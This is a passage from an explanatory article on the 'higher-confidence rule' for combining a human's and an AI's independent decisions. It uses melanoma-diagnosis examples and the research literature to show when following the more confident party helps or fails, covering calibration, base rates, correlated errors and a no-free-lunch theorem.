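# Choosing between a human decision and an AI decision by which is more confident

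## What is the rule, and when does it change an outcome?

Many institutions now have two opinions on the same case, one from a person and one from an AI system, and must reach a single decision. Under the higher-confidence rule, one of the simplest ways to do this, the person and the AI answer independently, each answer comes with a confidence, and the answer with the higher confidence becomes the decision. Psychologists first studied the rule in pairs of people and call it maximum confidence slating, a term from Asher Koriat.

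A dermatologist examines a dark mole, decides that it is not a melanoma, and writes down a 70% chance of being right. A model given photographs of the same mole classifies it as a melanoma with 85% confidence. The clinic uses the more confident answer without discussing the case or examining the mole again, so it treats the mole as a melanoma. If the dermatologist had written 90%, the clinic would have used the dermatologist's answer instead.

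### The procedure and its ties

Written as an algorithm, the rule runs as follows:

1. The human records an answer and a confidence before seeing the AI's output.
2. The AI produces an answer and a confidence without the human's.
3. If the two answers agree, that answer stands.
4. If they differ, the answer with the higher confidence stands.
5. If they differ and the confidences are equal, a tie-break chosen in advance settles the case, usually a random draw.

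Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, used this version, including the random draw, in an experiment where people and a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, state the rule equivalently for questions with two possible answers. Each party gives a probability that the condition is present, and the final answer is the one from the party whose probability is further from 0.5. The dermatologist's probability of melanoma was 0.30, which is 0.20 away from 0.5, and the model's was 0.85, which is 0.35 away, so the model's answer is used.

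People often report confidence on coarse scales, which produce more ties than exact percentages would. Nguyen and colleagues gave both parties a four-point scale. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalysed diagnoses from radiologists who rated their confidence in a mammogram reading on a five-point scale, and from readers of spine X-rays who could choose only low or high. If two parties use all the points equally often and independently of each other, they will tie in a quarter of cases on a four-point scale and in half on a two-point scale.

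Ties still occur when real ratings cluster in part of the scale. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested a melanoma model against dermatologists on 1,571 suspicious lesions from seven German hospitals, with confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 for both. The dermatologists mostly chose 3, 4 or 5, while the model's ratings spread over the whole scale. The study found only a low correlation between the two sets of ratings. If they were independent, these frequencies would imply equal confidence on about 21% of lesions.

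Ties in confidence can be broken at random or avoided by normalising the ratings. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied the rule to pairs of people. With the raw ratings, they broke ties at random and repeated the exercise a hundred times for each pair so that chance would not favour either member. When they normalised the ratings before applying the rule, to remove personal habits in the use of the scale, no ties remained. However, small differences in those habits then decide cases in which both people gave the same rating.

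### Neighbouring arrangements

Under a threshold rule, only the AI's confidence determines who decides: above a cut-off the AI's answer stands, and below it a human decides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) works out where the cut-off belongs if the human is equally confident on every case. It belongs at the level of AI confidence where the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the human. With a human like that, the higher-confidence rule is itself a threshold rule, with the human's fixed confidence as the cut-off. If the human's confidence varies, the two rules can choose differently. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, the threshold rule selects a model at 85% confidence over a dermatologist at 95%, and a dermatologist at 55% over a model at 65%. The higher-confidence rule would make the opposite choice in both cases. The threshold rule has the practical advantage that the human doesn't have to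 look at every case. A trained deferral policy also divides cases between the human and the AI, but it learns the division from past cases and their outcomes.

In another arrangement, the usual one in practice, the AI is an adviser, and the human sees its answer before deciding. People who decide this way take their own confidence into account, but they don't strictly follow the higher-confidence rule. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer conflicted with the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials when their own confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and in 35.9% when it was at the highest. If the AI had rated its confidence on the same scale, the rule would, except in ties, always have switched to the AI's answer at the lowest level and always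 have kept the participant's at the highest, but participants departed from this fairly often at both levels.

Independent answers can also be used in a procedure that ignores confidence. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares a human's decision with an AI's and obtains another human judgement if they conflict, so a human always approves the result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this procedure with the adviser arrangement using a signal detection model, a standard mathematical model of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. When the humans are accurate and the AI is not, the adviser arrangement can compete only if the human generally distrusts the advice but still recognises the rare occasions when the AI is right. The higher-confidence rule does not require the human to make this distinction and relies on the two confidence reports instead.

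### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence here means a party's stated or computed probability that its own answer is right. With two possible answers, it runs from 50% to 100%, since anyone below 50% should switch to the other answer. A rating from 1 to 5 is a cruder measure, because a "4" has no fixed probability attached to it.

Such reports can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers that a calibrated party gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. Li and colleagues compute it by sorting a party's N answers into M groups by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

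ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the m-th group. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a party's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the average level. Psychologists also call it metacognitive sensitivity. Its usual measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with equal confidences counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

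Three imaginary parties, each right in 80 cases out of 100, show how far the two properties can diverge.

| Party | Confidence reports | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on every case | 0 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 90% on 50 cases (45 right), 70% on the other 50 (35 right) | 0 | 0.66 |
| Inflated | 99% on the 80 right answers, 90% on the 20 wrong ones | 19 points | 1.00 |

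The flat party is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish one case from another. The inflated party is badly calibrated, since the answers it gives with 90% confidence are all wrong, yet anyone who knew this pattern could pick out every error. The higher-confidence rule can't use the pattern because it only compares the two stated confidences. When the two parties are paired, the rule adopts the inflated party's answer every time, because 90 and 99 both exceed 80. It ends with 80 right answers, the same as if the inflated party had decided alone.

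Researchers do not always distinguish between the terms "calibration" and "discrimination". Nguyen and colleagues, for example, call an AI "well-calibrated" when it draws its confidence from people with an AUROC of at least 0.65, but AUROC measures discrimination.

### Only disagreements count

The rule can change the outcome only when the human and the AI disagree. If they agree, their shared answer stands, right or wrong, however confident each of them is. When they disagree and there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so the rule's choice determines whether the final answer is correct. With more than two possible answers, they can disagree and both be wrong.

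Suppose that a human and an AI have answered 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The human scores 72 and the AI 80. They disagree on 32 cases, with the human right on 12 and the AI right on 20. Both are right on another 60, so a judge who always picked the right party would score 60 + 32 = 92. This is the perfect-choice ceiling, because both are wrong on the remaining 8 cases.

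The higher-confidence rule scores 60 plus the number of disagreements it settles correctly. Always following the AI settles 20 of the 32 disagreements correctly, so the rule must settle at least 21 correctly, or about 66%, to beat the AI. Doing better than a coin flip is not enough, because a coin flip would settle about 16 correctly and score 76, halfway between the two parties. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that, in general, picking at random in disagreements yields the average of the two accuracies. In that paper, complementarity means a combined accuracy above that of the better party, which here is above 80.

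How many disagreements the rule must settle correctly to beat the better of the two parties depends on how often each party is right. If the human and the AI were each right in 16 of the 32 disagreements, the rule would have to settle more than 16 correctly. If the AI were right in 30 and the human in 2, the rule would have to settle more than 30 correctly, and even a perfect rule would gain only 2 cases over the AI alone.

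Ties in confidence also raise the share of the other disagreements that the rule must get right. Suppose 8 of the 32 disagreements in the original example are ties, and a coin toss settles them. The coin gets about 4 right, so the rule needs at least 17 of the remaining 24, or 71%. Giving ties to the AI instead would keep the AI's accuracy on those 8 cases, but that means knowing beforehand which party is more accurate, which the rule doesn't otherwise require.

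Of the 1,571 lesions that Heinlein and colleagues collected, the dermatologists were right on 1,239 (79%) and the model on 1,220 (78%). At least one of them was right on 1,456, which puts the perfect-choice ceiling at about 93%. They must therefore have disagreed on 453 lesions (29%), with only the dermatologist right on 236 of these and only the model right on 217. Because they were so evenly matched, the rule would beat both by settling just over 52% of the disagreements correctly. That leaves plenty of room for the rule to help if all errors count equally, but a clinic would not count them equally, and which disagreements the rule gets right would matter to patients as much as how many. The model found 602 of the 653 melanomas and the dermatologists 479, while the dermatologists were right on 760 of the 918 other lesions and the model on 618.

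Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the general condition for beating both parties. It applies to any way of combining two-option answers that respects agreement, meaning that it keeps the parties' answer whenever they share one. The higher-confidence rule does so by construction. A rule of this kind beats both parties exactly when it passes two tests:

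- **Human Correction:** when the rule sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the rule sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time.

When the rule picks the AI's answer, it is right exactly when the AI is. Its accuracy can therefore differ from the AI's only through cases where the two disagree and it picks the human's answer. If the human is right in most of those cases, the rule is more accurate than the AI. Likewise, it is more accurate than the human if the AI is right in most of the disagreements where the rule picks the AI's answer.

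In the 100-case example, suppose the rule follows the human in 10 disagreements and is right in 7, and follows the AI in the other 22 and is right in 17. It passes both tests and scores 60 + 7 + 17 = 84, which is 4 more than the AI (7 − 3) and 12 more than the human (17 − 5). Now suppose the human is surer in more of the disagreements, so that the rule follows the human in 16 and is right in 7, and follows the AI in the other 16 and is right in 11. The rule still settles 18 of the 32 disagreements correctly, which is better than a coin toss, but it is wrong in 9 of the 16 where it departs from the AI. It scores 78, which is 2 fewer than the clinic would get by always following the AI.

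When one party is more accurate overall, the rule only needs to be compared with that party, because a rule that beats the better party also beats the worse one. In the example, the AI is more accurate, so the rule beats both parties exactly when the human is right in most of the cases where the human disagrees with the AI and is more confident.

Campagner and colleagues studied seven clinical datasets in which clinicians, rather than a fixed rule, made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. In three, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians failed the test of Human Correction. For instance, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were right 202 times.

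## When should the more confident party be the one to follow?

An institution can check Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction only after it knows the outcomes. Until then, it has to judge from the confidences themselves whether to follow the more confident party. In probability theory, following the more confident party is the best way to settle a disagreement if several conditions hold, but each of them can fail in ordinary practice.

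### The favourable case

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and the true answer is yes in 50% of cases (the base rate). Also suppose that both parties are calibrated and that their signals (whatever each has gathered about the case) are independent given the truth. Among melanomas, for example, learning that the human missed one doesn't change the chance that the AI missed it too, and the same is true of errors on harmless moles.

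The argument is easiest to make using odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds of yes by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is when the answer is yes than when it is no. Here, o_B is the base-rate odds of yes, and o_H and o_A are the odds that the human and the AI report.

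1. A calibrated human starts from the base rate and adds evidence, so o_H = o_B × L_H, where L_H is the likelihood ratio of the human's evidence. Hence L_H = o_H / o_B.
2. In the same way, L_A = o_A / o_B for the AI.
3. Likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, so the combined odds are o_B × L_H × L_A.
4. Putting the reports back in gives:

combined odds = (o_H × o_A) / o_B

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the same formula and explains why it divides by the base rate. Both reports already contain the base rate, so multiplying them without dividing would count it twice.

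At a base rate of 50%, o_B is 1 and drops out. If the human answers yes with confidence h and the AI answers no with confidence a, the combined odds of yes are h/(1 − h) × (1 − a)/a. These odds exceed 1 exactly when h is greater than a, so the more confident party's answer is more probable. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion from voting theory in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. When voters are independent and their confidences are accurate, the optimal rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that it is correct. Two less confident voters can together outvote a more confident third, but when there are only two voters, the more confident one always decides the result.

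If a human answers yes at 70% confidence and an AI answers no at 90%, the human's odds of yes are 7/3 and the AI's are 1/9. Multiplying them gives odds of 7/27, or a probability of about 21%. Choosing the AI's "no", as the rule does, is therefore right, but that answer has about a 79% chance of being correct, not the 90% the AI reported. If the human had also answered no at 70%, the chance would have been about 95%.

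How much does the rule gain under these conditions? Suppose also that neither party tends to be surer when the answer is yes than when it is no. Then the rule's accuracy is simply the average, over all cases, of the higher of the two confidences. That average can't be lower than either party's own average confidence, which for a calibrated party equals its accuracy, so the rule never does worse than the better party. Whether it does better depends on how much the confidences vary. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, describe three calibrated parties that are all right 70% of the time:

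- One reports 70% on every case. Two such parties always tie, and the pair stays at 70%.
- Another reports 60% on two-thirds of cases and 90% on the rest. Two of these reach 77% under the rule.
- The last either guesses, at 50%, or is certain. Two of these reach 82%.

Calibration matters because the rule compares the two confidences directly. If both parties exaggerate their log-odds by the same factor, the rule still picks the same party. A distortion in only one party is more dangerous. If the AI's answers at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time, the combined probability of yes in the example would be 61%, and the human's answer would be the better one. Weights fitted to past outcomes can correct some of these mismatches.

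### When the condition is rare

If the two reports are still yes at 70% and no at 90%, but the base rate is lowered to 10%, the base-rate odds become 1/9, the same as the AI's odds. The combined odds are (7/3 × 1/9) / (1/9) = 7/3, so the probability of yes is 70%, as the human reported. The AI's report only restates the base rate and adds no evidence about the case. The human has found evidence strong enough to raise the probability from 10% to 70%, a likelihood ratio of 21. The rule still selects the AI's answer because 90% is higher than 70%.

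The loss can cancel out everything the human contributes. Suppose that 10 of 100 cases are positive and the AI, which has learned nothing about individual cases, answers "no, 90%" to all of them. The human answers "yes, 70%" to 10 cases, of which 7 are positive, and "no, 97%" to the other 90, of which 3 are positive. Both parties are calibrated (up to rounding). The human is right in 94 cases and the AI in 90. They disagree only on the 10 cases where the human answers yes. The AI is more confident in all 10, so the rule follows it and is also right in 90 cases overall.

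In general, the party answering yes should prevail whenever o_H × o_A is greater than o_B, but the rule always compares the product with 1. At a base rate of 10%, a human "yes" at 70% should stand until the AI's confidence in "no" passes about 95%. The error shrinks as the base rate approaches one half. In the lesions that Heinlein and colleagues collected, 42% were melanomas. At that base rate, and if the other conditions held, a dermatologist's "melanoma" at 70% should stand until the model's confidence in "no" passes just over 76%. The rule would therefore be wrong only when the model's confidence fell between 70% and that level.

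When a condition is rare, agreement can be misleading. If both parties answer "no, 60%" at a base rate of 10%, each has found evidence that raises the probability of yes from 10% to 40%. If their evidence is independent, together it raises the probability to 80%. The best answer is then yes, although both parties said no, and a rule that always keeps a shared answer cannot choose it. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) calls this failure of unanimity a well-known puzzle.

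### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, the best answer can be one that both parties rank second. Suppose a lesion is A, B or C, all three are equally common, and the two parties assign them the following probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AI | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Combined | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Each value in the last row is the product of the two probabilities in its column (0.025, 0.160 or 0.055) divided by the sum of the three products, 0.240. The human's answer is A and the AI's is C. The rule picks C because the AI's confidence, 0.55, is higher than the human's, 0.50, but C has a 23% chance of being right. The best answer is B, which neither party chose. Both considered B fairly likely, whereas the AI had almost ruled out A and the human had almost ruled out C.

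The rule can't find B because it looks only at each party's first choice. A better procedure would need probabilities for every option, and people seldom supply them. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) call it impractical to ask a person for their confidence in every possible label. They instead collected a single rating of low, medium or high for the label the person chose. An AI usually has the full set of probabilities, but finding the answer requires the person's probabilities too.

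### Errors that the two parties share

Independence given the truth is the hardest condition to secure, because the human and the AI usually look at the same thing. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists reading the same X-ray. If the image is poor, it misleads them all, and in the worst case their combined opinions contain no more information than one opinion.

The less confident party can also be the right one to follow when the two parties' evidence overlaps. Suppose that the base rate is 50% and the AI sees only a photograph of the mole, which supports "no" at 90%. The dermatologist sees everything in the photograph that the AI sees, and also knows the patient's history, which favours melanoma by 21 to 1. Combining the two, the dermatologist arrives at "melanoma, 70%". This is the correct probability because it already takes account of the AI's evidence, so the dermatologist's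 answer is the better one. Choosing the more confident answer would mean following the AI. Multiplying the two parties' odds would also wrongly favour "no", because it would count the photograph twice.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, produced this double counting in an experiment on skin lesions. They combined an image classifier with simulated humans, using a formula that assumes independence, and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. Good calibration helped reliably only when the two parties had different information. The combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated classifier when the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but with the worst-calibrated one when the simulated human was a copy of the same classifier.

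How much shared errors weaken the rule depends on whether the two parties are equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues modelled each party as having an underlying score for every possible label, with the two parties' scores correlated for any given true label. On noisy photographs of objects, they estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and an image classifier, and about 0.7 between two people. The classifiers were convolutional networks, so the 0.4 figure reflects the technology of that time. The table shows the accuracy that the higher-confidence rule would reach in a simplified version of their model, with two equally common answers and calibrated confidence on both sides.

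| Correlation | Both parties at 75% | Human at 70%, AI at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 78% |

When the human and the AI are equally accurate, correlation reduces the gain from following the more confident party but never turns it into a loss. This rule remains the best available way to settle a disagreement, because neither party's confidence should get more weight than the other's. When the AI is more accurate, the rule barely improves on the AI alone at a correlation of 0.4 and does worse at 0.7. Much of the human's signal is then a noisier copy of the AI's, so the human's confidence should get less weight than its face value. At a correlation of 0.4, a human should overrule an AI that is 70% confident only when the human is more than about 86% confident, whereas the rule would follow the human at 71%.

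More recent models also share errors with people. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 overstates how alike the forecasters are, because the error on a yes-or-no question depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.96 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.4 of Steyvers and colleagues, who measured correlation with the truth held fixed.

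Byun and Wilder proved that a person who doesn't know how good an AI is can always benefit from it if its errors are negatively correlated with the person's own and its predictions have at least some known connection with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the person's own signal noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. They also tried to make the errors less similar by changing the model's instructions. Asking it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on the questions about future events and to −0.34 on the social science experiments. No other instruction produced a negative correlation on either set.

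### When one mistake costs more than the other

The analysis so far has treated all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that missing a melanoma does nine times as much harm as removing a harmless mole. If the probability of melanoma is p, leaving the mole alone has an expected harm of 9p, and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Removal is better whenever p is above 10%. In the original example, with a base rate of 50%, the combined probability was 21%, so the clinic should remove the mole. The rule instead adopts "no", the more probable answer, so the clinic would leave the mole alone.

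Costs and base rates enter the comparison in the same way. The party answering yes should prevail when

o_H × o_A > o_B × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is smaller when a condition is rare, and also when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Medical screening often combines the two, so the rule errs towards missing cases there. With a base rate of 10% and misses nine times as harmful as false alarms, a human "yes" at 70% should stand unless the AI is more than 99.5% confident in "no". The two effects could cancel if a condition were rare but false alarms were more harmful than misses, and the correct dividing line would then be 1 again.

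When one kind of error is worse than the other, the combined probability also matters, and the higher-confidence rule does not provide one. Tammet and colleagues point out that quite different formulas can lead to the same yes-or-no decision when the threshold is 50%. For reports of 70% and 10%, the plain average is 40%, the geometric average of the odds gives 34%, and multiplying the odds gives 21%. All three are below 50%, and for two parties and two answers, all three formulas always agree with the higher-confidence rule at that threshold. If the clinic operates on anything above 30%, however, the two averages lead to an operation and the product does not. The correct formula depends on how the parties' information is related. Multiplying the odds is correct when the evidence is independent, and the geometric average is correct when the two reports repeat the same evidence. The plain average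 is correct when the reports describe different possible situations that are equally likely.

### Calibration alone guarantees nothing

An institution may not know how the parties' errors are related. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that a sensible rule can then do worse than the less accurate party, even if both parties are calibrated.

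Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns two or more calibrated parties that each give a probability of yes, and any fixed procedure that always turns the same probabilities into the same answer. They call a procedure reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party on every possible population of cases. They call it non-collaborative if it essentially always follows one particular party, except in cases where another party is completely certain. They prove that every reliable procedure is non-collaborative, so any procedure that really uses more than one party will do worse than all of them on some population. Their examples of such procedures include following the most confident party, averaging the probabilities, and taking a majority vote.

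An example built on their proof shows how this can happen. A human and an AI each assess 32 lesions on patients' backs. The human recognises ordinary moles with certainty but can't tell melanomas from irritated moles, while the AI recognises irritated moles with certainty but can't tell melanomas from ordinary moles.

| Lesions on the back | Number | Human's report | AI's report | Rule's answer |
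|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 3 | melanoma, 60% | harmless, 90% | harmless (wrong) |
| Irritated moles | 2 | melanoma, 60% | harmless, 100% | harmless (right) |
| Ordinary moles | 27 | harmless, 100% | harmless, 90% | harmless (right) |

Both parties are calibrated. The human is right 3 of the 5 times they answer "melanoma, 60%", and the AI is right 27 of the 30 times it answers "harmless, 90%". The human makes 2 errors, on the irritated moles, and the AI makes 3, on the melanomas. The rule also makes 3 errors, because it follows the AI on the melanomas.

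Suppose there are also 32 lesions on patients' faces, with the same number of each type but with the two parties' abilities exchanged. On these lesions, the human confuses melanomas with ordinary moles, and the AI confuses melanomas with irritated moles. The human makes 3 errors and the AI makes 2. The rule again makes 3, this time by following the human. Over all 64 lesions, the human and the AI make 5 errors each, and the rule makes 6.

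At least one party is right about every lesion, so the perfect-choice ceiling is 100%. The parties disagree on 10 lesions, and the rule gets 4 of them right, while a coin toss would get 5 right on average. The rule also fails both tests that Campagner and colleagues proposed. On the backs, it picks the AI in five disagreements, and the AI is right in two. On the faces, it picks the human in five, and the human is right in two.

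This happens because the AI's 90% on the backs is an average over 30 lesions. The 27 it gets right are ordinary moles, where the human already agrees with it. On the other three, the human answers "melanoma, 60%", the AI answers "harmless, 90%", and the AI is wrong every time. When the human answers at 60%, the human is right all three times if the AI answers at 90%, and never if the AI is certain. A confidence that is calibrated on its own is therefore no longer calibrated once the other party's answer is known. The rule only makes a choice when the two answers conflict, and a party's overall calibration is a poor guide to its accuracy in those cases.

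The low base rate, 6 melanomas among 64 lesions, does not explain why the rule makes more errors than either party. Suppose we add 64 cases that mirror these, with every true answer and every report reversed. Half of the 128 cases are then positive and both parties are still calibrated, but the rule makes 12 errors while each party makes 10. Independence is the only condition the example does not meet.

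The proof generalizes this construction. If a procedure doesn't always follow the human, it must overrule the human on some pair of reports, such as "melanoma, 60%" from the human and "harmless, 90%" from the AI. We start with cases that produce those reports and that the procedure gets wrong. We then add separate cases for each party, with the opposite truth, that the party confuses with the original ones, until its stated probability is correct. In the example, 3 melanomas need 2 harmless moles for the human and another 27 for the AI. Each party is certain and right about the cases added for the other. On this population, the human beats the procedure and the AI does no worse than it. A similar population exists on which the AI beats the procedure, and joining the two gives a population on which both the human and the AI beat it.

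When the reported confidence levels are 60% and 90%, the rule is less accurate by under two percentage points, but the gap can be larger. With levels of 75% and 80%, the same method gives 32 cases in which each party makes 4 errors and following the rule produces 6, so the rule is right in 81% of cases and each party alone in 87.5%.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a harmful population exists for every procedure that uses both parties, but not that hospitals or courts often encounter one. In the example, each party is certain about exactly the cases that mislead the other, and real errors may be much less neatly arranged. The theorem's wording also requires a deterministic procedure, so the higher-confidence rule falls slightly outside it by breaking ties at random. This does not affect the counterexamples, which contain no ties.

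The result also applies only to questions with two possible answers, scored by accuracy. Peng and colleagues note that it doesn't obviously extend to questions with more answers, and that a different measure of success can reverse it. For example, when the parties give probabilities and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, averaging their probabilities never does worse than the worst party.

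De Oliveira and colleagues studied someone who knows how informative each source is on its own but nothing about how the sources are related, and who wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed. With two possible truths and two possible actions, the best guarantee comes from using the single best source and ignoring the others. This holds whatever the payoffs, so even if one kind of error is worse than the other, that alone does not justify combining the sources. It also holds when the sources are experts who report their beliefs.

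Their example is a treatment that is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to a patient with flu, where the two diseases are equally common. Coughing occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever in 50% and 10%. Treating everyone who coughs yields 8.5 per patient on average, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, treating anyone with either symptom would yield 8.75. But it might be that every Covid patient with a fever also coughs and no flu patient has both symptoms, in which case the same policy would yield 7.5. Compared with treating everyone who coughs, treating on either symptom would gain 0.25 if independence holds and could lose 1.0 if it doesn't. Whether to take that risk depends on how plausible the unfavorable case is, which can't be determined from a theorem about guarantees.

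The advice changes when there are more than two actions. De Oliveira and colleagues add a flu treatment that can be given separately from the Covid treatment. The best guarantee then comes from using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment, since each is the better guide to that decision.

Peng and colleagues identify two features that explain why other methods of combining judgements succeed, one of which is independence. It underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a majority of independent jurors, each right more often than not, is more accurate than any one of them. Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone can ensure independence between a human and an algorithm. Giving the two parties different information seems to bring them closer to it, as with the simulated human who knew only the patient's details.

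The other feature is knowledge of how the parties behave together, learned from past cases that record both reports and the outcome. A clinic with such records for the 64 lesions would notice that whenever one party answered "melanoma, 60%" and the other "harmless, 90%", the lesion was a melanoma. If it treated that combination as a melanoma from then on, it would classify all 64 correctly. Trained deferral policies are one way to learn from such records.

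The more confident party is also the one to follow when it is certain, provided it is calibrated. A calibrated party is never wrong when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, and no information from the other party can change that. A clinic can therefore follow one party unless the other is certain. On the 64 lesions, following the human unless the AI is certain leads to 3 errors, compared with 5 for the human alone and 6 for the higher-confidence rule. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to the automated systems that make line calls in tennis.

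Even a very confident party can be the wrong one to follow. An AI that answers "harmless, 99%" can be calibrated and still be wrong on every lesion where the human disagrees, as long as those lesions make up no more than 1% of the cases where it gives that answer. An institution will also struggle to establish that the answers a party gives with certainty are never wrong, because 300 such answers without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

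## What happened when pairs of people were combined this way?

Whether the rule works depends on how confidence and errors are related, which psychologists have studied mostly in pairs of people. In the first of these studies, *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people viewed the same two displays, one after the other, for less than a tenth of a second each. Each display had six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they discussed it until they reached a joint decision. The researchers compared the pair's sensitivity, meaning how sharply answers changed as the odd patch became easier to see, with that of each member.

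In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity did better together than their better members did alone. In the second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's displays on some trials. On those trials, the pairs no longer reliably beat the better member. When one person's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than the better member alone.

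Two more experiments tested whether the pairs needed to talk. In one, fourteen pairs could share only their answers, and they did no better than their better members, although they learned the right answer after every trial. In the other, eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they still did better than their better members.

### Why similar ability matters

Bahrami and colleagues explain these results with a model in which partners communicate only their confidence. Each person perceives a difference in contrast, x, which is positive if the odd patch seems to be in the second display and negative if it seems to be in the first. The perception is noisy, with standard deviation σ. A person's confidence depends on the size of x/σ, and the pair follows whoever has the larger value. This is the higher-confidence rule, carried out in conversation. The pair's sensitivity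 follows in four steps:

1. When two people disagree, x₁/σ₁ and x₂/σ₂ have opposite signs, and their sum has the sign of the larger one. Following the more confident person therefore means following the sign of the sum.
2. If the true difference in contrast is d, the sum is on average d × (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂).
3. Each ratio has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of two independent ratios has noise with a standard deviation of √2.
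4. A person's sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ, so the pair's sensitivity is

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people are together 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. If each would be right 84% of the time about a particular patch, the pair would be right 92% of the time. The pair only breaks even with its better member when the other is 41% as sensitive (√2 − 1), which means being right about that patch 66% of the time. Below that, the pair does worse than its better member. The straight line that Bahrami and colleagues fitted to the second experiment puts the break-even point at about 43%.

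This is consistent with the earlier result that the rule never does worse than the better of two parties, which requires both to be calibrated and their evidence to be independent. When abilities differ in this model, at least one of those conditions fails. If all the odd patches are equally faint, x/σ overstates the less able person's chance of being right compared with the other's. If the patches vary widely in contrast, x/σ can be a calibrated guide for both people, but their errors are then not independent, because a faint patch is hard for both to see.

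### Pairs who never met

Discussion involves arguments and persuasion as well as confidence, so these experiments don't isolate the rule. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, removed the discussion by combining the answers of people who had worked alone. Forty students each did the same 256 trials of the contrast task and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat paired students with similar scores and excluded one pair because a member had given 50% confidence throughout, which left 19 pairs. Koriat then standardised the confidence ratings to give everyone the same average and spread, and took each pair's more confident answer on each trial.

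Choosing the more confident member's answer gave 69.88% accuracy, compared with 67.82% for the better member alone, and was more accurate in 18 of the 19 pairs. The pattern was the same with raw confidences. Adding a third person to each pair and taking the most confident of the three answers raised accuracy to 71.88%.

The gain was consistent but small compared with what was possible. Koriat's supplementary figures imply that an average pair disagreed on about 99 of the 256 trials. Following the more confident member settled about 56% of those disagreements correctly, compared with 51% for always following the better member. Choosing the correct answer whenever either member gave it would have produced an accuracy of about 87% across all trials.

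In a second study, Koriat asked 60 students which of two European countries had the larger area or population, pairing the countries at random so that the questions would be typical of their subject. The rule again beat the better member, by 3.0 points for area and 2.3 for population.

### Questions that mislead most people

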